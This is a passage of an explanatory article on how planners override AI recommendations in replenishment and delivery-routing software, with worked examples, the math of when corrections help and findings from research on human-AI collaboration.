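# Human overrides in AI logistics planning: how they work and whether they improve results

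## Planning systems and the ways a person can change a plan

Companies that sell or move physical goods decide every day, often for thousands of products, how much to order, what to pack together and which van goes where. Planning software computes recommendations for these decisions, such as a forecast, an order quantity, a price, a packing instruction or a route. A person can usually change or replace a recommendation, and any decision to do so is an override. The planner is the person responsible for the plan, whether their job title is buyer, merchant or dispatcher.

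Planning systems differ in how much control they give a person. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person accepts or changes each decision before it takes effect. *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Venkatachalam and Narayanan, 2026) describes this as the typical way companies run their planning tools. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, guides it or steps in. Under full automation, the company carries out the algorithm's decisions with no person involved in each one.

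### From data to delivery

Most planning systems have the same basic structure. They take in data such as past sales, stock on the shelf, addresses, drivers' hours and supplier lead times (the time between placing an order and receiving the goods). A forecasting model estimates what is not yet known, usually demand. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan within a set of constraints, uses the estimate to propose quantities or routes. A person or a rule then makes the final decision based on the proposal, and people in warehouses and vans carry it out.

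Replenishment is the ordering of stock to replace what a shop or warehouse has sold or will sell. AWS's *Business workflow* describes how this works in AWS Supply Chain, a planning product from Amazon's cloud-computing division. On a schedule, the software reads the latest data and produces a list of purchase order requests. If a product lacks a lead time or a stock figure, the software lists a "plan exception" instead, and a planner has to supply the missing data before the next cycle. Requests that meet the company's approval criteria go through automatically, and the rest wait for a person. The company's purchasing system then turns approved requests into orders. Each order comes back with a reference to its original request, so the company can compare what the software proposed with what the company bought.

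Delivery routing has the same parts but relies less on forecasting. Timefold's *Real-time planning*, from the manual of a commercial routing product, gives small worked examples. The input is two drivers, Ann and Beth, with their start locations and shift hours, and three jobs of two stops each. The output is an itinerary for each driver, with arrival times to the second. The system doesn't need to forecast demand because the jobs are already booked. The uncertain inputs are the travel times and the length of each stop, which Timefold sets at 20 minutes.

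The two cases also differ in how much the parts of a plan depend on each other. A shop's order for shampoo has little effect on its order for batteries unless the two have to share limited space on a truck. On a route, adding a stop at ten o'clock changes the arrival time at every later stop.

### Where a person can step in

A person can first change a plan at its inputs. *Working with Overrides*, from the software company SAS, defines overrides as adjustments that business users make to a statistical forecast to account for considerations that no model included. In AWS's product, according to its *Demand plan*, the planner drags a point on a graph or types over a row that starts as a copy of the system's median forecast. The software then adds the change into the totals above and splits it across the levels below (AWS, 2023). A planner who raises the forecast for the snack category therefore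 also raises it for individual SKUs (stock-keeping units, the distinct products that an inventory system counts) that the planner may never have looked at. A dispatcher changes an input by lengthening the time planned for a stop or removing a van that is in the garage.

A planner who adds a constraint leaves the estimates alone and restricts which plans the optimiser may choose. For instance, a client's contract may require a particular vehicle. *Pinned Assignments*, from the documentation of the routing company NextBillion.ai, describes a setting that ties a task to a vehicle as a non-negotiable rule. Dispatchers who lack such a setting use workarounds, such as narrowing a delivery window until only the right van can make it. NextBillion.ai warns that these workarounds can fail silently. If a travel-time estimate changes and a second van can now reach the client inside the window, the optimiser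 may send that van instead.

Entering a new forecast or constraint is an input adjustment, because the algorithm still computes the decision. An output override replaces the decision itself. Oracle's *Orders* describes a screen where the planner sees recommended purchase orders and transfers between warehouses and shops, types a different quantity into a line and approves it. In routing, the equivalent is dragging a stop from Beth's list to Ann's.

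People can also depart from the plan without changing it in the system. A driver may take another road or swap two stops, or a packer may use a bigger box. Any record of this comes from scanners and GPS traces, and the driver's reason often goes unrecorded.

Last, a company can switch the system off, wholly or in part. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Supply Chain Management, a planned order becomes a real one when a person or the software "firms" (releases) it. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* describes automatic firming, which a company can disable for chosen items by setting a few time limits to zero. The software still computes orders for those items but no longer firms them automatically.

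### A festival order, worked two ways

Suppose a shop sells 40 bottles of a drink a day. The next order has to cover 3 days, the company wants 20 bottles of safety stock (a reserve against surprises), and 50 bottles are in stock. The system computes:

40 × 3 + 20 − 50 = 90

The planner knows that a local festival falls on those 3 days and expects to sell 50 a day. The sales history has no record of the festival, so no forecasting model could have detected it from that data.

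A planner can raise the forecast to 50 or type 120 over the 90. If the planner raises the forecast, the system computes 50 × 3 + 20 − 50 = 120 and rechecks truck space and pack sizes. Suppose the drink ships in cases of 30 and the truck has room for three. The system then flags the fourth case as a conflict while there is still time to move something else to another truck. Typing in 120 gives the same number but skips those checks, so workers find out only at the loading dock that the fourth case doesn't fit.

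Some products check an output override afterwards. Oracle's software lists an exception when a changed quantity sends a destination more or less than it requires, or takes more from a warehouse than the warehouse has. This is a sensible guard against typing 1,200 for 120. It would presumably also flag the festival order, because with the forecast still at 40 a day, the software calculates that the shop requires 90. A change based on local knowledge can therefore trigger the same warning as a typing error.

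The less obvious difference appears in the next order. Suppose the supplier needs several days' notice, so the system must compute that order before any festival sales come in. The order covers 3 ordinary days at 40 bottles a day.

| | Planner raises the forecast to 50 | Planner types 120 as the order |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on record for the festival | 50 a day | 40 a day |
| Order for the festival | 120 | 120 |
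| Stock the system expects afterwards | 50 + 120 − 150 = 20 | 50 + 120 − 120 = 50 |
| Following order | 120 + 20 − 20 = 120 | 120 + 20 − 50 = 90 |

If the planner was right, the shop really has 20 bottles left after the festival. With the typed order, 90 more arrive. Customers want 120, so the shop is 10 bottles short. The planner's correct override still caused an empty shelf because the system treated the extra 30 bottles as surplus and ordered less to compensate.

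Typing in the quantity is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the planner wants 30 extra bottles because the supplier closes for a week. Demand won't change, so raising the forecast to get the bottles would put a false number into a record that other people use, perhaps to schedule staff. The forecast should reflect only what the planner knows about demand. The planner can account for a supply problem by entering a longer lead time, if the software allows it, or by changing the order itself. Researchers have tested in randomised trials whether input or output overrides earn more money in practice.

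### Holding one part still and solving the rest again

When a planner changes one part of a linked plan, the software commonly holds that part fixed and solves the rest again around it. Whether the override stays in the plan depends on the details of how the software does this.

In Microsoft's product, every planned order starts with the status "Unprocessed". The next planning run deletes all unprocessed orders, including any that a planner has edited, and computes new ones. Microsoft therefore recommends that planners set edited orders to "Approved". Later runs keep approved orders unchanged and count them as incoming stock. AWS's product protects an edited order only until the next scheduled run, which clears it. After changing a quantity or date, the planner marks the order as "Firmed" and reruns the plan manually, and the software keeps that order while recalculating the rest of the plan.

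By contrast, AWS's software saves forecast changes and reapplies them in the next cycle. The festival forecast of 50 will therefore still be there tomorrow, but the typed 120 will go back to 90 at the next scheduled run unless the order has already gone out. A planner who doesn't know this could reasonably conclude that the software ignores manual changes. Saving forecast changes also creates a risk, because somebody has to remember to remove the 50 if the city cancels the festival.

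Timefold's first example shows how the method works in routing. The morning plan gives Ann four stops and Beth two. Shortly before 10:00, an urgent job comes in with two stops far apart. The dispatcher adds it and sets a "freeze time" of 10:00. Any stop that a driver has finished, started or set off towards by then is "pinned", which means it stays as planned. This covers both of Beth's stops and three of Ann's, including one she will reach at 10:04:36. Only Ann's last stop and the two new ones can still move, and the solver (Timefold's name for its optimiser) puts the new ones at the end of Ann's day. She now gets back at 14:07 instead of 11:02. The drivers' total driving time rises from 1 hour 18 minutes to 3 hours 44 minutes, but delivery times don't change for anyone already waiting.

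The dispatcher can choose how much of the plan to freeze. In an example from Timefold, a driver finishes one stop at 09:00, and her next is at 14:00, an hour's drive away. By default, the software treats her as traveling to the afternoon stop from 09:00, so the dispatcher can't send her to an urgent customer at noon unless this default is turned off.

A planner can also pin a stop for reasons that aren't in the data. Timefold mentions a delivery time already promised to a client and equipment a driver has already loaded for a particular customer. A pin is a constraint with a very large penalty. If the solver moves a pinned stop to another driver, the plan loses 10 billion points, and if it shifts a pinned start time, the plan loses 100,000 points for every second of difference. These are "hard" points, which take priority over the "soft" points that measure efficiency. In Timefold's examples,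 the soft score is the driving time in seconds, written as a negative number (−4,705 for the morning plan), so no reduction in driving time can make up for breaking a pin.

That can add driving time, as a comparison of two Timefold examples shows. In one, a planner has pinned a job to Ann although Beth starts much closer. Ann drives 54 minutes to her first stop, and the two drivers together spend 2 hours 59 minutes on the road for four stops. In the earlier example, the morning plan covers the same four stops with 42 minutes of driving by a single driver, who leaves from where Beth now starts. The pin therefore adds 2 hours 17 minutes of driving, which may be worth it if the equipment is in Ann's van. But the plan shows the extra time only as a long day for Ann and doesn't label it as the result of an override, so anyone who judged the change only by whether the customer got the promised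 driver would miss it.

Timefold's *Non-disruptive replanning* describes a softer alternative to pinning, in which the solver may change a published plan if the gain outweighs a fixed penalty for each change. Its example is a conference timetable with a penalty of 1,000 soft points for every talk that moves. In the delivery example, where a point is a second of driving, the same penalty would let the solver move a stop only if the move saved more than about 17 minutes.

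Google's routing service has a graded scheme. The planner feeds an existing plan back in, and Google's *InjectedSolutionConstraint* sets out how far the optimiser may depart from it:

- Everything stays fixed, including the times, and the optimiser can add no new visits to the route.
- Times may shift, but each vehicle keeps its visits in the same order.
- The order may change too, though each visit stays with its vehicle or drops out of the plan.
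- Visits may move to other vehicles as well.

The planner sets the point in the route, by clock time or number of visits, at which each degree of freedom begins. Freedom can only increase as the route goes on, which suits a working day because the next stop usually matters more to the driver than a later one. Visits can also drop out of the route, so a dispatcher who allows changes to the afternoon to fit in one urgent job may find that another customer has lost a delivery.

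### Who has the last word

A planner can change only what the software's controls allow. Rules about authority determine whether anyone must review a recommendation and whose decision is final.

The strictest rule requires a person to approve every decision. In Microsoft's manual release, the planner ticks the orders to release and presses "Firm". A button beside it, "Firm all", releases every order on the list, ticked or not. A planner can therefore approve every order with one click a day, which looks the same to an outside observer as selecting orders individually.

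When a system accepts orders by default, planners have to step in to stop an order rather than to approve it. With Microsoft's automatic release, a company using the software sets a time fence, such as seven days, and each planning run releases every order whose start date falls inside it. A planner who disagrees with an order has to act before the run that would release it.

Exception review lies between these approaches and seems to be standard in replenishment software. Oracle's *Inventory Planning Optimization-Inventory Optimization* has planners review the recommendations that failed the automatic approval rules. Infor's software processes incoming requirements automatically unless a rule diverts them to a person. Infor's *Manual Approval Rules* gives two typical triggers, a new customer and a difference in quantity between the old plan and the new one. In Amazon's newest planning product,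 the company using it defines which metrics raise an alert and assigns a financial impact to each type of alert, and AWS ranks the alerts by that impact. Whoever sets these thresholds decides what planners see. The festival order would probably not be flagged, because 90 bottles is a normal recommendation for an ordinary week, so no rule would send it to the one person who knows about the festival.

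A company can also limit the size of an override. If planners may change an order by at most 20%, a typing error can't do much damage, but the festival planner can only raise the order from 90 to 108.

A planning system can also ask for a second person's approval. IBM's *Override rules*, written for order processing rather than planning, describes one way to do this. When a transaction breaks a validation rule, the software first checks for a rule that forbids an exception. If it finds one, nobody can approve the transaction. Otherwise, an operator or manager can. Microsoft notes that planned orders have no approval workflow of their own, unlike purchase requisitions and purchase orders, so a colleague's check on an overridden quantity may have to wait until the plan has produced one of those documents.

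Monitoring only, the loosest rule, puts the human-on-the-loop design into practice. Microsoft lets a company write a query, such as "all orders from this supplier", and run it as a recurring job that releases every matching order with no one present. In its manual, Microsoft warns that careless use can create "massive numbers of unwanted purchase, transfer, and production orders" and tells users to preview the selection first, but a recurring job is previewed only once, when someone sets it up.

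Product labels are a poor guide to which of these rules a company uses. AWS (2026) launched Amazon Connect Decisions, a planning product built from AI agents, on 28 April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions FAQs* says that the product recommends and "your team decides", which is human-in-the-loop. AWS's *Adaptive Intelligence* says that the same agents "make strategic decisions within guardrails you define", which sounds much more like human-on-the-loop. Both descriptions can be true of one product, depending on its settings.

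Most companies probably mix the rules, releasing cheap and steady items automatically and requiring approval for expensive ones. The mix can also change over time. Timefold's *Manual intervention* suggests that a new customer let the software optimise one region, depot or team first, keep the rest pinned, and widen the scope as trust grows. Companies make most of these choices on commercial grounds, although European law requires that a person be able to override some AI systems.

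### Reasons, records and undoing

A planner who changes a forecast in AWS's demand-planning product must choose a reason code: Promotion, Holiday, Seasonal, New Product, Product Rampdown or Others. A written note is optional. The codes are meant to let a company sort its overrides by reason later and see which kinds helped, but planners can code the same event differently. A festival could count as Holiday, or as Seasonal if it comes back every year, and a planner in a hurry may pick Others.

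The log records who made each override, when, why and by how much it changed the forecast. If several people change the same forecast, only the last change applies, but the earlier ones stay visible in the history. In SAS's forecasting software, an override is pending until the planner submits it. The planner can edit or delete a pending override, and it doesn't affect the final forecast.

Rollback means returning to what the system proposed. Planners using Oracle's software can restore all the recommendations behind a warning at once, or dismiss the warning and keep their own quantities. Rollback works until release, but once the truck has left, undoing an override requires sending another truck.

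Even a perfect log doesn't record what would have happened under the decision the planner rejected (the counterfactual). If the shop orders 120 bottles and sells 150 over the festival, the company can calculate that 90 would have been too few. But if a dispatcher keeps a job with Ann, the company never sees how the day would have gone with Beth. Forecast changes are the easiest to judge afterwards, because the company can compare actual sales with both the system's number and the planner's (as long as the shelf didn't run empty, since then sales understate demand).

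Newer products also use the log to learn from planners' decisions. AWS says that Connect Decisions learns when a team accepts, rejects or modifies a recommendation. Ozgur Dogan, the vice-president in charge of AWS Supply Chain, told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive that the system learns from a planner's action and spreads it "to everyone". If this works as described, a good correction in one shop improves orders in others, but a bad correction spreads too. AWS says its agents also learn from outcomes, which would be needed to catch bad corrections, but its FAQs don't explain how they do so.

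### What full automation saves and gives up

The arguments for leaving people out are that they take time, delay deliveries and make inconsistent decisions. A planner who spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 order lines needs 83 hours. Timefold's solver took about 30 seconds to produce each of the routes above, so if a dispatcher needs ten minutes to check one, that check is by far the slowest step and the vans have to wait for it. Two planners who see the same recommendation of 90 may order 90 and 110, and one planner may do both on different days.

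A company that automates a planning decision loses whatever the planner knew that wasn't in the data. Garg, Roy and Schmidt also describe a slower loss in *The Symbiotic Relationship of Humans and AI* (2025), an article for INFORMS, the professional society of operations researchers. When conditions shift, a model trained on past data needs a lot of new data to catch up, while a person may work out much sooner that demand fell because a competitor opened nearby. The company loses that inference, and its staff get fewer chances to practise making it.

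Full automation still relies on some human judgement. Hosseini Dolatabad points out in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* that an algorithm optimises the objective managers give it, within constraints they set. For example, somebody chose to hold 20 bottles of safety stock. A fully automated system applies that choice to every order, and nobody checks for an order where it is wrong.

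## When a human correction should improve a plan

A planner who reviews recommendations removes some errors and adds others. The review is worthwhile only if the planner removes more error than they add, and by enough to justify the time spent. For forecasts, this comparison can be expressed exactly.

### The variance condition

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) derive the condition under which a human correction should improve a plan. The derivation is in the web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a paper about a large field trial with a retailer's merchants. The algorithm's error, e, is the forecast minus actual demand, and h is the planner's change to the forecast. If the system forecasts 40 bottles and customers want 50, e is −10. If the planner raises the forecast to 50, h is +10 and the remaining error, e + h, is zero.

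Over many products, the usual measure of how far errors scatter is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a sum is a standard result:

var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2 cov(e, h)

The covariance, cov(e, h), measures how the errors and the changes move together. It is negative when the planner tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower forecasts that are too high. The left side of the equation is the error variance after the planner's changes, and var(e) is the error variance of the algorithm alone. The changes therefore help only if everything else on the right adds up to less than zero:

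var(h) + 2 cov(e, h) < 0, which means cov(e, h) < −½ var(h)

In the trial, var(h) was 2,361.16 and cov(e, h) was −2,064.82, so

2,361.16 + 2 × (−2,064.82) = −1,768.48

The merchants' changes passed the test, and the error variance fell by 1,768.48.

The covariance divided by the variance of the changes is 2,064.82 / 2,361.16, or about 0.87, so when merchants raised a forecast by 10 units, demand typically came in about 8.7 units above the algorithm's forecast. The break-even value for a 10-unit change is 5 units. The merchants overreacted slightly, and if the company had shrunk every change by 13%, the variance would have fallen by about 1,806 instead.

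A single forecast shows why the condition includes a half. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is 10 bottles too low. Adding 10 removes the error, adding 20 creates an equal error in the other direction, and adding 25 makes the error larger. A change in the right direction therefore helps only if the error is more than half the change.

Variance doesn't measure bias, which is the average error. If a forecast is 10 units too low every week, a planner who adds 10 every week will improve it without knowing anything about the week ahead. Kesavan and colleagues therefore warn that better accuracy doesn't prove that planners have private information, meaning relevant information that isn't in the algorithm's data. The planners may just be correcting a bias that software could correct automatically. In this trial, the merchants' average adjustment was only 0.32 units, so very little of the improvement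 came from correcting bias.

### How a well-informed planner can still do harm

Suppose a planner reviews forecasts for ten products. The planner knows that one forecast is off by 10 units and corrects it fully, which cuts the total squared error by 100. The planner knows nothing special about the other nine but adjusts each by 4 units because it looks slightly off. If those adjustments are unrelated to the real errors, each adds 16 to the total on average, or 144 for all nine. The total squared error therefore rises by 44 on average, even though the planner had real private information about one product and used it correctly.

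The same thing can happen within a single change. If every change is the sum of an informed part, which cancels error the planner knows about, and a random part, then cov(e, h) is minus the variance of the informed part, and var(h) is the sum of both variances. The condition then requires the informed part to vary more than the random part, so a planner with some knowledge can still fail to improve the plan if they also guess a lot.

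The obvious remedy is to adjust fewer forecasts. In the ten-product example, the planner would have done very well by changing only one.

In logistics, a correction can fail this condition and still improve the plan, or meet it without improving the plan, for several reasons. The most important is that squared error treats one bottle too many the same as one too few, while their costs usually differ. Suppose a shop with no safety stock hears that a street fair may add 30 bottles to demand, and the chance of the fair going ahead is 30%. Each extra bottle sold earns $1, and each one left over costs 25 cents to store. Ordering 30 more gains $30 with probability 0.3 and loses $7.50 with probability 0.7, for an expected gain of $3.75. But raising the forecast by 30 would increase its expected squared error from 270 to 630. The planner should place the larger order even though it would usually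 be wrong as a forecast.

Rekik, Glock and Syntetos (2017) modelled orders of this kind in *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions*. In their model, a manager receives a possibly false signal about demand and may or may not trust it. They show that adjusting the system's order is mathematically equivalent to calculating a new one from an updated demand estimate. In their simulations, adjustments were beneficial even when the probability that the signal was correct was unknown. However, the simulations used artificial data, so a company can't use them to judge how good its own managers' signals are.

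The condition also assumes that the order doesn't affect demand. If a bigger order fills a display at the front of the shop and more customers buy the drink as a result, the raised forecast comes true partly because the planner raised it.

Errors in a route's planned stop times can cancel out. If the software plans 20 minutes for each of the first two stops, but one takes 30 minutes and the other 10, the driver still reaches the third stop on time. If a dispatcher knows only about the slow stop and correctly lengthens it to 30 minutes, the predicted arrival at the third stop becomes 10 minutes too late.

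### What it costs to look

Suppose a planner checks 1,000 recommendations at 2 minutes each. At $40 an hour, the review costs $1,333. If the planner changes 100 of them, each change must gain $13.33 on average to cover the cost. If the planner changes only 20, each must gain $66.67 on average, because the company also pays for the 980 checks that led to no change.

The average gain per change includes the planner's mistakes. Say 60 of the 100 changes gain $40 each and the other 40 lose $30 each. The net gain is $2,400 − $1,200 = $1,200, or $12 a change. This planner is right more often than wrong, and their good changes gain more than their bad ones lose, but after the cost of review the company is still $133 worse off than if nobody had reviewed the plans.

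Exception review reduces the gain that each change needs to cover the cost of review. Suppose a rule sends the planner only 200 recommendations, including 80 of the 100 that the planner would have changed. The review now costs $267, so each change needs to gain only $3.33 on average. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the 20 changes that the rule missed. Those may have been the most valuable changes if they include the festival order.

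This calculation can understate or overstate the value of a review. An hour of review costs the company less than $40 if the planner is on a fixed salary and has no more useful work to do. A review may also pay for itself by catching one very costly error a year, such as an order for 12,000 bottles instead of 120, and an average over ordinary weeks won't include that saving. But the calculation leaves out the cost of delay, such as the wages of drivers waiting for their routes.

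### Why planners may never find out

A planner could in principle learn from experience which overrides to make, but they don't see what would have happened had they chosen differently. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem with a person who supervises a machine over a long series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy. The person updates a belief about whether the machine is the better judge, but can check its recommendation only when they act, because a doctor who takes no biopsy gets no lab result.

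A close parallel in logistics is the decision to stock a new product. Sales can show whether the product was worth stocking only if the shop orders it.

Suppose few new products sell well, and the algorithm is better than the planner at picking the ones that do. While the planner trusts the algorithm, they order what it recommends. Because successes are rare, even a good algorithm's picks include many flops. The planner sees these flops but not the ones they avoided by following the algorithm's advice. Their trust falls until they go back to ordering their own picks. They then see how those products sell whether or not the algorithm recommended them, which is a fairer test, so the algorithm looks good again and trust recovers. In their online appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when successes are rare enough, this cycle never ends, so the planner keeps overruling a better algorithm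 from time to time. If successes are common enough, the planner eventually learns that the algorithm is better.

The opposite failure occurs when the algorithm is worse than the planner and successes are common. A planner who trusts the algorithm sees mostly good sellers and never sees the good sellers it rejected. Depending on chance, the planner can become permanently convinced that the algorithm is better or come to recognize that it is worse.

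The person in this model has no prejudice against machines and updates their beliefs correctly on everything they see. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, stressed in a press release that systematic overriding need not come from "algorithm aversion", a general mistrust of algorithms. A manager who sees a planner overrule good recommendations year after year might reasonably blame stubbornness when the actual cause is lopsided evidence.

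Whether a planning job has this trap depends on what people can see afterwards. It is rarely a problem in forecasts of established products, but much more of a risk in choices of product, supplier or route. A company can get out of the trap by deliberately carrying out some of the recommendations that planners would have rejected. The person in the model never does this, because the stakes are high and they focus on getting each decision right.

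The same missing counterfactual makes it hard to tell which people benefit from an algorithm. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) observed each participant in an ordering game either with or without AI advice on any given task, so they could not tell whether the advice had helped a particular person. They proved that comparing the two groups still gives a minimum for the share of people who do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone.

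In an invented example, the AI alone earns $90, and 70% of people earn more than $100 with advice, but only 30% do without it. Even if everyone in the 30% is also in the 70%, at least 40% of people must earn more than $100 with advice and no more than $100 without it. With advice, these people do better than both the AI alone and themselves without advice. Estimating the two percentages requires one group with advice and one without, alike on average and large enough to compare, and a company with six planners doesn't have such groups.

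### How much weight to give the algorithm

Planners who disagree with a recommendation often settle somewhere between the system's number and their own. Ideally, they would use their own number when they know something important and stay with the system's otherwise, but people seem to be bad at this. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied how people combine an algorithm's advice with their own knowledge. According to the summary in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), they found that people often wrongly assume that relationships are linear.

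The simplest linear rule gives the planner's number the same weight every time. Suppose demand is 40 bottles a day in ordinary weeks and 50 in festival weeks, which are one week in ten. The system always forecasts 40. The planner guesses 46 in ordinary weeks, which is too high, and 50 in festival weeks, which is correct.

| Weight on the planner's number | Ordinary week | Festival week | Average squared error |
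|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 10.0 |
| 24% every week | 41.4 | 42.4 | 7.6 |
| 50% every week | 43 | 45 | 10.6 |
| 100% every week | 46 | 50 | 32.4 |
| None in ordinary weeks, 100% in festival weeks | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Averaging the planner's figure with the system's every week is slightly worse than ignoring the planner. The average is too far from the system's figure in the nine weeks when the system is right, and too close to it in the week when the system is wrong. The best fixed weight gives a modest improvement, but nearly all of the value comes from knowing when to change the weight.

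A planner can only correct a forecast properly if they know what the system has already taken into account. If the system's forecast of 50 already includes a festival, a planner who adds 10 for the festival counts it twice. An on-screen note such as "includes festival: +10" would prevent this mistake. Baek and colleagues list work by Balakrishnan and colleagues among attempts to improve joint decisions by making the algorithm more transparent.

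### No rule for combining is safe everywhere

It would be convenient to have a formula that takes the planner's estimate and the algorithm's and reliably does at least as well as either. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula exists, under these assumptions:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a delivery will be late, and the aim is to be right as often as possible.
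- Each party gives a calibrated probability. Of all the deliveries to which the planner gives an 80% chance of being late, 80% are late.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or a no. It has no random element and uses no other information.
- The guarantee has to hold in every possible setting.

"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" calls a rule for combining human and AI predictions reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, which is a very low bar. The paper proves that every reliable rule always follows the same party, unless another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever is most confident are therefore all unreliable.

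An invented set of ten deliveries shows how this happens. Both parties are calibrated. Each gives five deliveries an 80% chance of being late, and four of those are late. Each gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of those are late.

| Planner's estimate | Software's estimate | Deliveries | Late | Planner right | Software right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
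| 80% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **6** | **7** | **7** | **6** |

The planner and the software each get seven right alone. Following whichever is more confident gets six right, and so does averaging their probabilities, because the average of 80% and 40% is still above half. The planner's 80% is accurate across the five deliveries that received it, but not for the one where the software disagreed. Calibration doesn't measure how a probability's accuracy changes once somebody else's opinion is known. For the same reason, even a 95% estimate isn't safe to follow automatically. Only complete certainty is, because no further information can change it.

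The theorem concerns the worst case, not how often combining fails in practice, and Peng and colleagues describe two ways to avoid that failure. One is to combine parties whose errors are unrelated, like the jurors in the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet's theorem on majority voting. Pooling their opinions then helps. Such independence is hard to rely on in logistics, because a planner and a forecasting model mostly use the same sales history.

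The other option is to learn from past cases how the parties' estimates relate to the outcomes. In the table, both deliveries on which the parties disagreed arrived on time. A company that had seen this pattern many times could choose to predict a late delivery only when both parties do, and it would get eight right. Planning software that logs the recommendation, the override and the result collects the data needed to find such patterns. But the company needs many disagreements to find one, and the pattern may disappear when a new planner starts or the company retrains the model.

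A correction is guaranteed to help when whoever makes it is certain, which suggests a simpler design in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed should overrule a route across it, however confident the software is. If the dispatcher only suspects heavy traffic, overruling the route is not guaranteed to improve the plan.

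Most replenishment decisions are quantities, not yes-or-no choices, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the advice-weighting example suggests that the same difficulty arises with quantities, because a fixed rule for combining two numbers also did worse there than one of the numbers alone.

### Designing recommendations for people who won't always follow them

A company that expects overrides can also change what the system recommends. This is most clearly needed when decisions depend on each other. Suppose a shop sells 40 bottles a day and orders arrive the same morning. The algorithm would order 40 every day, while the planner is used to ordering 120 every third day. Either plan would meet demand. But if the planner accepts the algorithm's order of 40 on Monday and then returns to the old habit, the next order won't come until Thursday. The shop will have nothing to sell on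 Tuesday or Wednesday and will lose 80 sales.

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) model a person who, at each step, follows the algorithm with a certain probability, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they did before. In a small worked example, the old practice earns 0.5 and the algorithm's plan earns 0.55 if the person follows it completely. The plan leads to a situation that never came up under the old practice, and where following the old practice is a bad choice. If the person follows the algorithm less than 95% of the time, the company earns less than it did under the old practice. With adherence slightly below half, earnings fall to about 0.27. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large.

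A more realistic example is a machine that wears out. If people always follow the plan, the best plan is to start repairs when the machine reaches the fifth of eight stages of wear. Suppose the people running it have always waited and never repaired. If they follow that plan only some of the time, the plan can earn up to 13.34% less than one designed for their actual level of adherence. There is no loss if they follow it at least 88% of the time. The loss was also smaller, at most about 4%, where people already repaired the machine once it broke.

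The remedy is to compute the best recommendation assuming that the person will sometimes ignore it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this never does worse than the old practice, as long as the company knows what that practice was and how often people follow the advice. One warehouse company already uses a packing algorithm that anticipates deviations in a similar way. No adjustment is needed when decisions don't affect each other. A newsagent's daily orders come close to meeting this condition, because unsold papers are worthless the next day. But most stock carries over, and stops on a route always affect each other.

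The model assumes that people deviate from the algorithm without using any information the algorithm lacks. If the algorithm's plan is the best possible one, overrides therefore can't improve on it. This is an important limitation here because it excludes cases like the festival planner's.

McLaughlin and Spiess do allow for private information, which gives them a different reason to change the recommendation. Suppose a shop near a stadium sells 60 bottles on match days, three days in ten, and 40 on other days. The system doesn't have the match calendar, so its most accurate single forecast is the average, 46, which is wrong every day. If a planner knows the calendar and always enters 60 for match days, the system's number matters only on the other days, so it should recommend 40. By itself, 40 is a worse forecast than 46, but with the planner's corrections the shop gets the right amount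 every day.

One test of this idea was an online game in which 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about whether to hire made-up applicants. The participant saw the applicant's role and the algorithm saw the personality type. Using either piece of information perfectly would give the right decision 76% of the time. Participants could tell from the role that every engineer was a good hire, but they could be much less sure about sales and communications applicants.

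People without advice made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With advice from the algorithm that was most accurate by itself, they reached 76.2%, which is no better than that algorithm would have done without them. Another algorithm ignored the engineers and gave the best advice for everyone else, which changed its recommendation for only one of the five personality types. People who used it were right 81.6% of the time. They also rejected its advice more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%, so a company that judged the two algorithms by how often people followed them would have chosen the one that led to fewer right decisions.

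A more elaborate version also gave no advice when the participant was likely to know better. A perfectly rational user would have made one mistake in 25 decisions with it, but real participants scored 80.1%, no better than with the simpler design.

These participants had a chart showing exactly how role and personality type determined whether an applicant was good, and the researchers who designed the algorithms had the same information. A planning team has no such information and would have to work out from old records where its planners do well. If a company has records only of decisions made without advice, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on people's mistakes. This assumes that people are more willing to take advice where their own judgement is poor.

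The design also makes the company more dependent on the planner. If the planner at the stadium shop goes on holiday and a colleague approves every recommendation unchanged, the shop is 20 bottles short on each match day. With the ordinary forecast of 46, it would have been 14 short.

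## Company records of changed forecasts and orders

A company can measure how its planners' changes affect forecast accuracy if it records the system's forecast, the version the planner approved and the quantity customers then bought. It then compares the errors of the two forecasts. Changed orders are harder to judge because researchers have to simulate the stock that the rejected order would have left.

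### Forecast value added

The usual measure is forecast value added, the change in forecast error that one step of the process causes, such as a planner's adjustment. Companies commonly express the error as a percentage of actual sales and ignore whether the forecast was too high or too low. If the forecast is 100 bottles and customers buy 80, the error is 25%.

Suppose a planner reviews four products, and the system forecasts sales of 100 for each.

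| Product | Planner's forecast | Sales | System's error | Planner's error | Value added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drink | 120 | 125 | 20% | 4% | +16 |
| Crisps | 130 | 100 | 0% | 30% | −30 |
| Ice cream | 84 | 80 | 25% | 5% | +20 |
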